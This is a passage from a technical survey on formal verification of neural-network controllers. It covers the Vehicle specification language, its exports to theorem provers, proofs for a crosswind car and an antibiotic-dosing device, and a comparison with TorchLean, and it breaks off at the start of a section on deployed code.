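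Large inputs are also a problem because Gaussian elimination on n variables can take around n³ steps, or nearly 500 million for an image of 784 pixels. The compiler avoids this by first trying to solve for a whole tensor at once. In a robustness specification, the network's input is an image plus a perturbation, and one subtraction of tensors recovers the perturbation. If this fails, the compiler tries individual rows, and then individual elements. In tests with 100 to 6,000 inputs, Daggitt and colleagues found that compile time grew linearly for robustness and monotonicity specifications. When they forced the compiler to work element by element, robustness specifications quickly became impractical. All ten ACAS Xu properties, written with distances and angles in real units, compiled into 42 queries in about half a second.

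The compiler also looks for repeated uses of a network. A specification that requires f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1 applies f twice, and a naive translation would give the verifier two copies to analyse, which can increase its running time exponentially. After removing the user's variables, the compiler merges the copies whose inputs must be equal.

The compiler is therefore part of the trusted base. In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues reported Agda proofs that the translations to queries and to loss functions are sound, based on a formal semantics of Vehicle's core language. They give only an informal argument for the full query algorithm and leave the formal proof to future work. The working compiler is written in Haskell, and in 2026 they counted 60,000 lines of code linking it to training and verification tools.

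### Training against the same specification

Vehicle uses a differentiable logic to turn the specification into a loss function. This logic gives a formula a number that measures how false it is, rather than just true or false. The number changes smoothly enough for training to reduce it step by step.

DL2, one of the five such logics in Vehicle, translates a ≤ b into

max(0, a − b),

and translates "A and B" into the sum of the losses for A and B. The loss is zero when the inequality holds and otherwise equals the amount by which it fails.

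If the readings are again 1.8 m and 1.2 m and the network returns −0.9, the expression y + 2 × 1.8 − 1.2 equals 1.5, which exceeds the upper limit of 1.25. The loss is 0.25 for the upper limit and zero for the lower limit, so the total is 0.25. (DL2 treats a strict inequality slightly differently, but only when the two sides are equal.) Lowering the command by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.1, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the command. Once the command falls to −1.15, the loss is zero and this pair of readings has no further effect on training.

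The choice of logic affects what the network learns. If two conditions have losses of 0.25 and 0.1, DL2 adds them, so training works on both conditions. Gödel logic, another of the five logics, uses only the larger loss.

A formula that begins with "for all" covers infinitely many readings, so no program can add up the loss over every one. The compiler therefore separates the conditions on the readings from the conditions on the network. The conditions on the readings define a region, and the training program samples readings from it and calculates the loss at each one. In Python, the user loads the loss function with one call that names the specification, the property and the logic, then adds it to an ordinary training loop.

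Even a zero loss does not prove that the network satisfies the property. Suppose the network fails only when the current reading lies in one particular one-centimetre interval and the previous reading lies in another. These pairs of readings make up about two millionths of the permitted region, so 10,000 random samples would miss them all about 98% of the time. Even when a sample does reveal a serious violation, the average loss may barely change. If one command in 10,000 samples violates the limit by 1, the average rises by only 0.0001. The verifier therefore still has to check the trained network, and if it finds a violation, the engineer has to retrain the network.

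There is little evidence yet of how much this training helps. In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues used it to train a drug-dosing network with five inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, which Marabou then verified. They wanted to show that some network could satisfy the specification, and they did not compare it with a network trained on data alone. They did not use Vehicle's training route for the crosswind network. Cordeiro and colleagues call differentiable logic the weakest form of property-based training. Methods with stronger guarantees exist, but they usually support only a narrow range of properties. There is better evidence for a different method, training on whole sets of states, which made the network in the reachability competition's navigation benchmark much faster to verify.

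The dosing network also shows that mismatches can remain even with one specification. The printed specification requires that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak never exceed the limit. At the limit, only a dose of exactly zero satisfies this, which is hard for a network to learn and awkward for Marabou, which handles strict inequalities poorly. The exported version instead requires a dose that is above zero everywhere and below 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit. A patient exactly at the limit could therefore exceed it by up to about 0.00004, on a scale where the limit is 30. This excess is medically unimportant, but it makes the exported property slightly weaker than the printed one.

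### Nested quantifiers and multiplying cases

Vehicle's language can express properties that its verifiers cannot check. Negating a "for all" statement turns it into a search for a single input, but this may not work when a statement mixes "for all" and "there exists". For example, an engineer might require that for every current reading there is some previous reading at which the network leaves the velocity unchanged. A counterexample would be a current reading at which *every* previous reading leads to a change, and finding one input cannot establish that. The compiler reports an error for such nested quantifiers. It does accept a "for all" statement joined by "and" to a separate "there exists" statement, because it can query the verifier about each and combine the answers.

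Specifications can be more than 300 lines long, so an engineer may not see where an unsupported term comes from. The compiler finds the source by running its type checker again with rules that track linearity and quantifiers instead of ordinary types, and then reports how the problem arose.

The number of queries can also grow exponentially. In the first version of Vehicle, described by Daggitt and colleagues in 2022, every "or" led to a separate query. The later algorithm keeps alternatives together if they have the same solution for the user's variables, since VNN-LIB allows "or" within a query, but it still has to separate alternatives with different solutions. If a conversion divides positive readings by 4 and negative ones by 8, each input has two possible solutions, so n inputs could need 2ⁿ queries. Twenty inputs could need over a million.

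### Nonlinear specifications

Nonlinear terms can appear in constraints, such as the braking condition v² ≤ 2bd. If b is 5 m/s² and the software divides the distance d by 200 to get x₀ and the speed v by 40 to get x₁, the compiler can rewrite the condition as 1,600x₁² ≤ 2,000x₀. This is a valid VNN-LIB 2.0 constraint, but Marabou accepts only linear ones, so the user needs another verifier.

The other place is the conversion. If the software gives the network the logarithm of the distance, the compiler has to solve x = ln d for d. The solution, d = eˣ, is an exponential, which VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot express, so a verifier that handles squares and products would not help. Developers can plug a more powerful equation solver into the algorithm, but its solutions must still be expressible in the query format.

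Teuber and colleagues objected in 2024 that off-the-shelf verifiers handle only queries that are linear and "normalised", meaning that their constraints follow a fixed logical arrangement. Proof obligations from hybrid systems are usually neither linear nor normalised. Vehicle relaxes the normalisation requirement because its compiler accepts nested formulas and rearranges them. But rearranging formulas case by case can produce a huge number of combinations, which is the problem Mosaic was designed to solve. As for linearity, Daggitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that Vehicle cannot verify anything that Marabou cannot.

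By 2026, Daggitt and colleagues, now including Teuber, could answer that Vehicle's language already supported nonlinear specifications and lacked only a compatible verifier. Vehicle's developers could now connect it to one of the tools that solved the competition's nonlinear queries in July, but no one has yet shown that any of those tools can handle queries as deeply nested as those for collision avoidance.

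## Using the verified network property in a theorem prover

Marabou's result for the crosswind network is stored in a results file, while the inductive proof that the car stays on the road is in a theorem prover. Vehicle's third backend connects the two by translating the specification into code for the theorem prover.

### What Vehicle exports

The engineer runs two commands. `vehicle verify` sends the queries to Marabou and stores the results in a cache. `vehicle export` then writes a file in the theorem prover's language. With the names used in the last section, the two central lines of the Rocq version are:

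```
Parameter controller : Readings -> Command.
Axiom staysClose : forall r, inRange r -> closeToIdeal r.
```

The first line declares a function from two readings to one command without defining it, so a Rocq proof can refer to the network's output but cannot calculate it or use its weights. The next section discusses the reasons for this restriction. The second line lets proofs use the network's property, which is not itself proved in Rocq. The rest of the file defines `normalise`, `inRange` and `closeToIdeal` as in the specification.

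The axiom is the condition χ on the whole controller, expressed in metres. The file does not contain Marabou's queries, with constants such as 0.90625, so whoever writes the system proof never has to deal with the conversion lemma.

A theorem prover accepts an axiom without checking it. If no function satisfies the axiom, every statement follows from it, true or false. If the axiom is satisfiable but false for this network, the proof is valid but does not apply to the car. According to the Vehicle manual's chapter *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, exporting without naming a cache turns every property into an axiom. The exported file then contains no evidence that a verifier confirmed the property.

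### Detecting a retrained network

If the team retrains the network after finishing the proof, the ONNX file changes but the proof's text does not. Running Marabou again at every check would catch this, but it would be too slow because Agda users often run the type checker several times a minute. Daggitt and colleagues therefore store a hash of each network and dataset file in the cache. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes it. When Agda checks the exported file, a macro calls Vehicle, which compares the stored hashes with those of the current files and looks up the stored result. The proof fails if the network file has changed.

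Agda runs the macro only when it first checks the exported file or when that file's text changes, so it can fail to detect that someone has replaced the network during a session.

In Rocq, an engineer who names the cache gets a lemma instead of an axiom, and a proof command compares the hashes in the same way. The feature is recent, and an earlier edition of Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* describes it as missing. Daggitt and colleagues list Rocq as supporting the cache, but the Rocq files printed in their 2026 paper contain plain axioms. Even with the lemma, Rocq relies on Marabou's stored answer and does not prove the property itself. Certificates that a theorem prover can check would remove this dependence, as a later section explains.

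### Locales in Isabelle and opaque functions in Imandra

Isabelle/HOL has a construct called a locale, which groups some unspecified objects with assumptions about them. Vehicle exports the crosswind network as such an object and its property as an assumption:

```
locale Crosswind =
  fixes controller :: "Readings => Command"
  assumes staysClose: "∀r. inRange r --> closeToIdeal controller r"
```

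A theorem proved inside this locale holds for every function that satisfies the assumption, so it has almost the same form as the system lemma, χ(h) ⇒ Φ(W(S(h))). If no function could satisfy the assumption, the theorems inside the locale would be vacuously true, but the rest of the Isabelle development would be unaffected. In Rocq, by contrast, an unsatisfiable axiom would undermine every theorem that could use it.

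Applying the locale's theorem to a specific network requires a concrete function and a proof that it satisfies the assumption. This step currently happens outside Isabelle. The Isabelle backend does not use the cache, so users must check for themselves that the exported file still matches the specification and the network.

Imandra, a commercial theorem prover that banks use, is based on a subset of the programming language OCaml. Vehicle exports the network to Imandra as a function marked opaque, and the property as an axiom. This axiom has the same risks as the Rocq one, and the Imandra export also has no cache.

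### One Vehicle function, two translations

Vehicle has a single type, `Bool`, for everything that is true or false. Agda and Rocq distinguish Booleans, which are values the theorem prover can compute, from propositions, which are statements that someone may be able to prove even if no program could decide them.

The difference matters when a specification uses the same function in both ways. Here is an example from Daggitt and colleagues with some of the names changed, where f is a network:

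```
neg : Bool -> Bool
neg b = not b

step : Real -> Real
step x = if neg (x <= 0) then 0 else 1

@property
dips : Bool
dips = neg (forall x . step x <= f x)
```

The function `step` returns 0 for positive numbers and 1 for all others. The property requires the network's output to fall below `step` for at least one input.

No single Agda version of `neg` works in both `step` and `dips`. In `step`, Agda must compute `neg (x <= 0)` to choose a branch, so `neg` has to work on Booleans. In `dips`, `neg` applies to a statement about infinitely many inputs and an opaque network. Agda cannot compute whether that statement is true, so the statement must be a proposition, not a Boolean.

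Vehicle could have asked users to mark which is which, but people who train networks may never have met the distinction. Its type checker works it out instead:

1. It replaces each Boolean operation with an overloaded one, which has a Boolean version and a propositional version.
2. It looks for places that allow only one version. The condition of an `if` must be a Boolean, and a `forall` is always a proposition.
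3. The definition of `neg` contains neither, so the checker leaves the choice open and gives `neg` an extra parameter for it.
4. The use of `neg` in `step` fixes the parameter as Boolean, and the use in `dips` fixes it as propositional.
5. A specialisation pass replaces the general `neg` with two ordinary functions, `negBool` and `negProp`.

If a user puts a `forall` inside the condition of an `if`, the requirements of the two constructs conflict, and Vehicle reports an error instead of generating invalid code. Translation to Imandra is straightforward because every proposition in Imandra is already an executable Boolean function.

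### What the soundness theorem leaves out

Daggitt and colleagues prove that this translation preserves meaning. If it succeeds on a well-typed specification, the result is also well typed and differs only in its Boolean expressions, each of which becomes one or more equivalent expressions. The proof assumes that the type checker, the constraint solvers and the specialisation pass are correct. These components perform nearly all of the translation, so the theorem mainly shows that the design is correct if they are. The proof is on paper. In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues reported Agda proofs for the translations to loss functions and queries, but not for this translation.

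The theorem covers only the steps up to an intermediate language that all four backends share. For each theorem prover, another 700 to 1,000 lines of Haskell then turn this language into text, and an error in that code can change the specification's meaning. The crosswind file for Rocq, as printed in the 2026 paper, seems to contain such an error. The specification scales a reading r to (r + 4)/8, but the Rocq definition has no brackets around the sum. By the usual rules of precedence, it means r + 4/8, which just adds a half to the reading.

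If the actual file has the same fault, the axiom concerns a conversion that Marabou never checked. A Rocq proof could still succeed, because the induction needs only the axiom, but it would apply to a car whose software adds half a metre to each reading and passes the sum to the network unscaled. The Agda and Imandra versions of the file divide the whole sum by 8.

### Four theorem provers compared

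Daggitt and colleagues measured how much code they needed for each theorem prover. Dependent types are types that can contain values, such as "tensor with exactly two elements". The companion library is the code that each theorem prover needs to interpret Vehicle's output.

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent types | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tensor library existed already | No | No | Yes | No |
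| Tensor library (lines) | 192 | 939 | 783 | 1,055 |
| Rest of companion library (lines) | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| Backend in Vehicle (lines of Haskell) | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Cache support | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In the talk *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt (2026) estimated that adding a theorem prover takes about 800 lines of Haskell and 200 lines in the prover. The table supports this estimate for the three academic systems, as long as a tensor library exists. Even Imandra's total is small compared with the 60,000 lines that connect Vehicle to training and verification tools.

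The line counts are little help in choosing a theorem prover for a project. Vehicle's developers supported Agda first because they knew it well, but its standard library has no tensors, differential equations or standard real numbers. Vehicle therefore exports real numbers to Agda as fractions. This is sound only if the network avoids functions such as tanh, whose values are generally not fractions.

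MathComp, a large mathematical library for Rocq, has real numbers, derivatives and limits. It had no tensors, so the team built them on top of its matrices, and their code is now part of MathComp.

Most existing theorem-prover work on cyber-physical systems uses Isabelle/HOL, which already had tensors. But an Isabelle tensor's type does not include its shape, so adding two tensors of different shapes gives an undefined value rather than a type error. Vehicle's type checker rules out such mismatches before export. The backend also defines a separate Isabelle type for each shape a network uses, to preserve the shape.

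Imandra can search for counterexamples automatically, but its standard library has no exponentials, logarithms or derivatives. Daggitt and colleagues think adding them would be mostly an engineering task.

The crosswind car needs only addition, multiplication and comparison, so none of these gaps affects it, and the team proved it safe in all four systems. Each proof follows the induction from the section on splitting a system proof. In Agda, a function takes the current state, a wind shift and a sensor error, and returns the next state. The theorem is that the car is on the road after any list of permitted shifts and errors, however long.

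In 2022, when Vehicle supported only Agda, Daggitt and colleagues pointed out that the network had 20,000 nodes, over a thousand times as many as in earlier theorem-prover proofs about systems containing networks. This is a fair measure of what the tools can handle together, but Agda does no extra work for a large network, since the same induction would work for one with five nodes.

### A device that doses an antibiotic

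Daggitt and colleagues used Rocq to prove the safety of a drug-dosing device controlled by a neural network. Unlike the crosswind model, which advances in discrete steps, the drug's concentration in the blood changes continuously, while the network chooses doses only from time to time. To their knowledge, this was the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover of infinite-horizon safety for a continuous system with a neural controller. The earlier results by Teuber and colleagues used KeYmaera X, which is specialised for hybrid systems.

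This example uses the device from the section on splitting a system proof. Its network chooses each dose of vancomycin, and Φ requires that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceed a safe limit.

The plant is a one-compartment pharmacokinetic model, which treats the body as a single volume of blood, V. The absorption rate kₐ determines how quickly a dose enters the blood, and the elimination rate kₑ determines how quickly it leaves. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes a concentration of

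C(D, t) = (D/V) × kₐ/(kₐ − kₑ) × (exp(−kₑt) − exp(−kₐt)).

This starts at zero, rises while absorption dominates, and then falls towards zero. It peaks when its derivative is zero, at

t\* = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ).

At that moment kₐ exp(−kₐt\*) equals kₑ exp(−kₑt\*), and the height of the peak simplifies to (D/V) exp(−kₑt\*).

Take the rates in the paper's example command, kₐ = 3.5 and kₑ = 4.5. Then

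t\* = ln(3.5/4.5) / (3.5 − 4.5) ≈ 0.251 time units,

and the height is exp(−4.5 × 0.251) ≈ 0.323 times D/V. With V = 10 and a limit of 30, the values in the exported file, a dose of 900 peaks at about 29.

That file swaps the two rates, so the peak comes at the same time but reaches 0.415 D/V. A dose that takes the first patient from zero to exactly 30 would take the second to about 38.6, so a network verified for one patient may overdose the other. Vehicle exports the parameter values stored in its cache, so the printed command and the printed file probably come from different runs.

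### Induction over the doses

The network property ψ requires the current concentration plus the new dose's peak to stay within the safe limit. The device must also wait at least t\* between doses. This network reads the patient's data without scaling, so ψ and χ are the same condition.

The Rocq proof is by induction on the number of doses. Let c be the concentration when the device gives another dose. By the induction hypothesis, the concentration stays within the limit up to that moment. Afterwards, the earlier doses contribute at most c in total because they are all past their peaks, and ψ ensures that c plus the new dose's peak does not exceed the limit.

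To see what the waiting time contributes, let the device give 900 units to a patient with no drug in the blood, using the first pair of rates. It then gives a second dose, as large as ψ allows, either after t\* or before it:

| Time of second dose | Concentration at that time | Largest dose that ψ allows | Highest concentration afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.5 | 262 | 23.6 |
| 0.1 | 21.1 | 275 | 37.3 |

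With the early dose, the network satisfies ψ but the patient still ends up almost 25% over the limit, because the first dose has not finished entering the blood.

The first row also shows that ψ is conservative. It adds the whole current concentration to a later peak, even though some of the earlier drug has gone by then. A tighter condition could allow larger doses, but it would have to account for when the patient received each earlier dose.

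In Rocq, the total concentration is a sum over all doses, where each term is the maximum of zero and C. The maximum excludes doses the device has not given yet, for which C would be negative. The proof relies on derivatives, but a maximum of two functions may have no derivative where they cross. The team therefore proved a general lemma about the derivative of a maximum away from such crossings, and this lemma is now part of MathComp's analysis library. The whole proof is about 1,200 lines long. It contains roughly 860 uses of basic proof commands and relies on about 200 different library items.

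### Bounds for the irrational terms

Vehicle cannot compute the two exponentials in the formula for the peak, which are generally irrational, so the engineer supplies a lower and an upper bound for each one as parameters. In the exported file they are

0.3227 ≤ exp(−kₐt\*) ≤ 0.3228 and 0.4149 ≤ exp(−kₑt\*) ≤ 0.4150.

The specification uses whichever combination overestimates the peak. Here the estimated peak is 4.5/10 × (0.4150 − 0.3227), or 0.04154 per unit of drug, while the true value is 0.04149. The approximation reduces the largest permitted dose by about 0.1%.

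If kₐ is smaller than kₑ, then kₐ − kₑ is negative and the specification needs the opposite bounds. An `if` selects the bounds. In Rocq its condition must be a Boolean, while its branches are propositions about the network, so the dosing specification needs the distinction between Booleans and propositions that the `neg` example illustrates.

Vehicle cannot check the engineer's bounds. Rocq checks them with CoqInterval, a library that computes guaranteed bounds on expressions such as exponentials and logarithms. Rocq also has to handle the requirement on the waiting time, because t\* contains a logarithm.

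Marabou verified the dosing network for temperatures from 36.5 to 40, white blood cell counts from 7.5 to 20, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100. The Rocq model keeps these four inputs constant throughout the treatment, although a fever may go down. This restriction is small because the verified property covers every combination within the ranges, so the induction should also work if the values change between doses but stay within those ranges.

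### Where the statements do not quite match

The theorem in the paper assumes that ψ holds for every concentration up to and including the limit. At the limit, ψ allows only a dose of zero, but the exported properties described in the last section require every dose to be above zero. No network can satisfy both, so the exported properties, as printed, cannot establish the theorem's hypothesis.

This looks easy to repair. The theorem could use a slightly higher limit, with an extra step to show that the concentration is below 30 again by the next dose. A reader can easily overlook a small difference between two formulas, but Rocq would reject an attempt to derive one from the other.

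The printed theorem also covers only the drug that the device gives. The patient's starting concentration influences the first dose, but the model does not add it to the total. If a patient starts at 20 and receives a dose that peaks at 10, the theorem bounds only the 10. The real total should still stay within the limit if the earlier drug is past its peak and the device measures all of it, because the same induction applies, but that would be a different theorem from the one in the paper.

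### A simple model of the patient

The Rocq proof starts from the formula for C(D, t) rather than from the differential equations that the formula solves. The formula is standard, so this is a minor gap. Proofs for plants without such a formula would need more theory than the library contains, mainly a general theorem that differential equations have unique solutions.

Patients differ from the model in larger ways. nlmixr2's *Alqahtani 2018 vancomycin* documents a model fitted to 28 adults who had heart surgery and received vancomycin as a 30-minute infusion into a vein. This model has two compartments, so the drug also moves between the blood and other tissue. Clearance, the rate at which the body removes the drug, depends on kidney function and a blood protein. The induction could probably be adapted, since an infusion's contribution also rises and then falls, but the formula for the peak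 and all the constants would change.

Even within the one-compartment model, a patient's rates may change during treatment. If failing kidneys reduced the elimination rate from 4.5 to 3, each dose would peak 23% higher than the verified property assumes. Measuring the concentration before every dose shows how much drug is left, but it does not correct the predicted peak of the next dose. The model also gives the network the exact concentration, whereas the crosswind proof allows for sensor error. If the device's reading were 1 unit too low, the patient could go 1 unit over the limit.

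The exported example hardly tests repeated dosing. Its doses are 2 time units apart, eight times t\*, and less than 1% of a dose's peak concentration remains when the next is given. After the first dose, the current concentration therefore hardly affects what ψ allows. The theorem is stronger than the example suggests, because it covers intervals as short as t\*, where the drug does build up.

Finally, a controller can be safe without treating the patient effectively. The printed specification accepts a network that never gives any drug, and the exported version accepts one that always gives 0.0005 units. Daggitt and colleagues do not report how well their network treats patients. An engineer could add a second linear condition, such as requiring the network to give at least 100 units whenever the concentration is below 10. Marabou could check this along with the first condition, but proving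 that the concentration stays high enough to treat an infection would require another induction in Rocq.

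## One language for everything, or an interface between tools

The Rocq proof about the dosing device relies on Marabou's result about a network that Rocq cannot inspect. Some researchers prefer to define, train, run and verify the network in the same language as the proof. Others want a small specification language that connects separate tools, as Vehicle does.

### Two routes in one roadmap

Cordeiro and colleagues describe both routes. Their ideal is a single dependently typed language, whose types can express full specifications. Programmers would use it to write the whole training pipeline and to prove that training converges, the tensor operations are correct and the trained network is robust.

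In such a language, a program serves as its own proof certificate, which the type checker verifies. The implementation gap would close because code has to match its type. If a specification requires real numbers, a programmer cannot supply machine floats, since nobody can prove that floats satisfy the laws of real arithmetic. The programmer has to describe the floats accurately or weaken the specification. However, one call to an ordinary numerical library such as OpenBLAS would break the guarantee, so someone would have to verify the library or generate equivalent code from the specification.

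The embedding gap would remain. The conversion from metres to scaled numbers would be an explicit function in the language, but someone would still have to translate the proof between the two.

Cordeiro and colleagues think a second route, formal interfaces, is more realistic in the short term. It keeps an expressive specification language at the top, but the compiler passes each task to an existing tool. The developers of each tool would publish a formal description of what it accepts and guarantees, and ideally the tool would return a proof certificate with every result. Engineers could then replace one verifier with another that meets the same description. Makers of critical software already work this way with SPARK and JML. Cordeiro and colleagues judge that formal interfaces would address every missing feature except the implementation gap.

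They give two reasons for settling for less than the ideal. Existing training frameworks and verifiers have been in development much longer than any replacement, and type checkers are still slow on specifications this complex. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what is feasible now.

### Earlier attempts

Researchers have tried putting networks inside proof languages. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached, such as "a number between 0 and 1", and robustness can be written as a refinement of a network's input and output types. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Kokke and colleagues' work on this idea as evidence that the checking is slow. Others have represented trained networks in Isabelle/HOL, Imandra and Rocq. According to Daggitt and colleagues, all three efforts scaled poorly and supported only three kinds of operation.

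### Six reasons to keep the network outside

Proof languages such as Isabelle/HOL, F\* and Dafny usually call automatic solvers from within, so users write everything in one place. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle goes against this trend, and they give six reasons:

1. PyTorch has about 3,500 operators and a trained network may have millions of parameters, so even representing a realistic network in a theorem prover seems impractical.
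2. Training a network to satisfy ψ requires libraries such as PyTorch or JAX, and they knew of no theorem prover that could work with these.
3. If the network has a large input, translating ψ into verifier queries may take too much computation inside a theorem prover.
4. Engineers often deploy controllers on custom chips, and no theorem prover they knew of supports this.
5. Training and verification tools built inside one theorem prover would be of no use in the others.
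6. Machine-learning engineers might use Vehicle from Python, but few of them would agree to work in a theorem prover.

### TorchLean

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest counterexample so far. It lets users define, train, run and verify networks in Lean, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover.

A tensor's type in TorchLean includes its shape, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible shapes. A network's definition doesn't fix the type of number, so the same definition works with real numbers in a proof, 32-bit floats when the network runs, and intervals when calculating bounds.

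TorchLean translates a network into a graph with one node for each operation, then runs, differentiates and bounds that same graph. George and colleagues proved that the translation preserves meaning for a simple class of programs, but left the general case to future work. They also proved that backpropagation over the graph computes the true derivative in real arithmetic, provided the derivative rule for each operation is correct. The project's current documentation, LeanDojo's *TorchLean*, reports proofs of these rules for nearly all operators.

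Interval arithmetic is the best-supported method for computing bounds. George and colleagues proved that, for the operations they cover, every value the graph computes lies inside the interval calculated for its node. But as in the cart example, intervals do not track how variables depend on one another. Suppose the crosswind car's network computes the ideal command, −2s' + s, exactly. If both readings vary by up to h around some point, the command varies by up to 3h, and so does 2s' − s. Interval arithmetic adds these variations to give a deviation of up to 6h, although the true deviation is zero. To get below the tolerance of 1.25, the tool has to divide the range of each reading into 16 parts, making 256 boxes. Linear bounds of the kind α,β-CROWN uses would need only one box, but TorchLean has soundness proofs of these bounds for only some operations.

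TorchLean can also use an outside verifier without trusting it. The verifier supplies a certificate with bounds for every node. A checker written in Lean recomputes each node's bounds from those of the nodes before it and rejects any that don't match. If the verifier split the inputs into regions, the checker also confirms that they cover the whole range.

Lean's own methods are still weak. On 30 robustness queries about a digit classifier, interval bounds proved none and linear bounds proved 6. An external optimiser proved 13, but the Lean checker must accept those results before they count.

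TorchLean defines 32-bit floating-point numbers bit by bit. George and colleagues proved that each basic operation on them returns the exact result correctly rounded, as long as nothing overflows. They explicitly assume that a real processor behaves the same way, and the proofs don't cover code that runs on a graphics processor.

### The controller example

George and colleagues tested TorchLean on a learned controller u of width 100, together with a learned Lyapunov function V. If f describes the plant, the rate at which V changes is

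∇V(x) · f(x, u(x)).

The goal is to prove that V is never negative in a region and that this rate is negative there, except at the target.

The experiment covered the stage that searches for states violating these conditions, so that further training can remove the violations. A Python version took about 0.015 seconds, and 9 of its 10 candidate states had a positive loss. TorchLean, using its bit-level arithmetic, took about 1,212 seconds, and 7 of its 10 had a positive loss. TorchLean was roughly 80,000 times slower, probably in large part because software has to emulate every floating-point operation.

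TorchLean also calculated an upper bound of about 0.187 on the loss throughout a small box of states. A positive loss normally marks a violation in such a search, so a proof would need an upper bound of zero. These results show that the whole workflow can run inside Lean, but they do not verify a controller. Vehicle's route has produced two verified controllers, for the crosswind car and the dosing device.

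### Which reasons still stand

The objection about training is much weaker now. TorchLean trains networks with the usual optimisers, and on a graphics processor it uses LibTorch, the library underneath PyTorch. But George and colleagues did not design it for speed, and they suggest training large networks elsewhere and importing the weights. TorchLean's users also have to choose the loss function, whereas Vehicle's compiler derives one from ψ.

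The argument from scale is also weaker now that TorchLean supports convolutions, attention and many other operations. A controller needs few of PyTorch's 3,500 operators anyway. The dosing network, for example, uses only linear layers and ReLUs. Proving strong properties inside the theorem prover remains hard, as the 6 results out of 30 suggest.

TorchLean does not really test the objection about compilation. For the digit classifier, a Python script converted the standard query files into a simpler format before Lean read them. A user who states ψ in Lean and relies on Lean's own bounds needs no queries. For a controller with two or five inputs, the overhead is negligible on either route, so the objection matters mainly for controllers that take camera images as input.

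Custom hardware is still a problem. George and colleagues say that an embedded device would need either a small interpreter for the graph or generated C or Rust code, and someone would have to connect the behaviour of that interpreter or code to the Lean definition. Vehicle does not prove this connection either. It does keep the network in ONNX, which other deployment tools can read, but this advantage is more about convenience than safety.

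The argument about reuse holds in full, because someone working in Isabelle/HOL cannot import a TorchLean result. It also applies to Vehicle in one respect, since Vehicle supports four theorem provers but not Lean. Daggitt and colleagues needed about 1,200 to 2,600 lines of code to support each of the four.

TorchLean partly addresses the adoption problem by letting an engineer add one line above a PyTorch or JAX model and keep working in Python. It captures the model's graph and checks its structure and types, while PyTorch or JAX still does the computing. According to LeanDojo, these checks do not prove that the graph matches the Python program. Used this way, TorchLean is an interface between tools, and the engineer still depends on an unproved export step, which the single language was supposed to remove.

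### What each route has to trust

Suppose two teams verify the same crosswind controller, each by a different route. Neither has to trust the training code, because they verify the controller after training. The table lists what must be correct.

| Item | Vehicle, Marabou and Rocq | TorchLean |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Rocq's kernel | Lean's kernel |
| Meaning of the network | Marabou's interpretation of the ONNX file | Definitions in Lean, plus the import step if the team trained the network in Python |
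| Statement of ψ | Vehicle's translations for Marabou and for Rocq | One statement in Lean |
| Proof of ψ(N) | Marabou | The Lean checker, wherever it lacks a soundness proof, and the software that runs it |
| Conversion from metres | A match between the specification and the car's software | A match between the Lean definition and the car's software |
| Arithmetic on the device | An assumption that rounding does not matter | An assumption that the processor matches the 32-bit model |
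| Plant | The model of the car and the wind | The same model |

The approaches differ most in how they state and prove ψ. Daggitt and colleagues accept that Vehicle enlarges the trusted base, but they consider a mismatch unlikely because Vehicle's language is small. The missing brackets in the printed Rocq file suggest that mismatches can occur. TorchLean doesn't need to translate ψ, because the checker and the system proof can use the same definition.

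How much TorchLean helps prove ψ(N) depends on how the team uses the checker. LeanDojo distinguishes a checker accepting a certificate from a Lean proof that the property holds. The proof also requires a theorem that the checker is sound and kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted the certificate. George and colleagues ran the checks on the digit classifier with Lean's fast built-in floats, which the kernel cannot reason about. A team that did the same for the car would have to trust Lean's compiler and the processor's arithmetic as well as the checker. That may still be better than trusting Marabou's entire search, but it is not a proof in Lean.

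### Adding a plant and all future time

Vehicle's approach already supports infinite-horizon theorems, but a plant that, unlike the dosing model, has no explicit formula would need more mathematics than Rocq's MathComp Analysis library contains. The library mainly lacks a general version of the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which gives conditions for a differential equation to have a unique solution, and a theory of how solutions evolve. Daggitt and colleagues call these additions modest. They also point out that researchers have formalised differential dynamic logic in Isabelle/HOL, Rocq and PVS, so proofs in that logic could use the property Vehicle exports.

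A TorchLean user could prove the crosswind theorem by the same induction as in the other theorem provers. The user would define one step of the car and the wind in Lean, prove the system lemma for every function that satisfies ψ, and apply the lemma to the actual network. George and colleagues have proved a similar result about Hopfield networks, which repeatedly update their own state. No update raises a quantity called the energy, and they used this to prove that the network eventually settles. Their proof covers any number of steps but involves no plant or disturbance.

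A continuous plant would take more work. The Lyapunov check covers inequalities at each state in a region. Turning them into a theorem about all future time requires defining the plant's trajectories in Lean, proving that they exist and showing that they never leave the region. Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, already includes a version of the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which covers local existence. The check also assumes that the controller reacts continuously, so a controller that runs ten times a second would need a separate argument for the time between runs.

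Daggitt and colleagues know of no practical case in which a system proof depends on the network's internals, but this kind of proof may be one. When V is itself a network, the condition contains V's derivative, which a theorem prover cannot calculate if V is an undefined function. TorchLean can calculate it because the network's graph is part of the language. For properties that mention only a network's outputs, the two approaches could be combined. Daggitt and colleagues suggest importing a verifier's proof into Isabelle/HOL and applying the locale's theorems to a concrete network, which would remove the need to trust the verifier's answer.

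## From the verified model to the code that runs

Even if a theorem prover had checked every step of the crosswind proof, the proof would still be about a mathematical function, not the program the car runs. Several tools change the network between the training framework and the car's processor.

### What happens after training

Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion from a training framework to ONNX as largely manual and unverified, and no tool translates the file back. If the team verifies the ONNX file but deploys the original network, a conversion error means the proof may not hold for the deployed network. The error does little harm to the proof if the device's code also comes from the ONNX file, because the verifier and the device then start from the same network.

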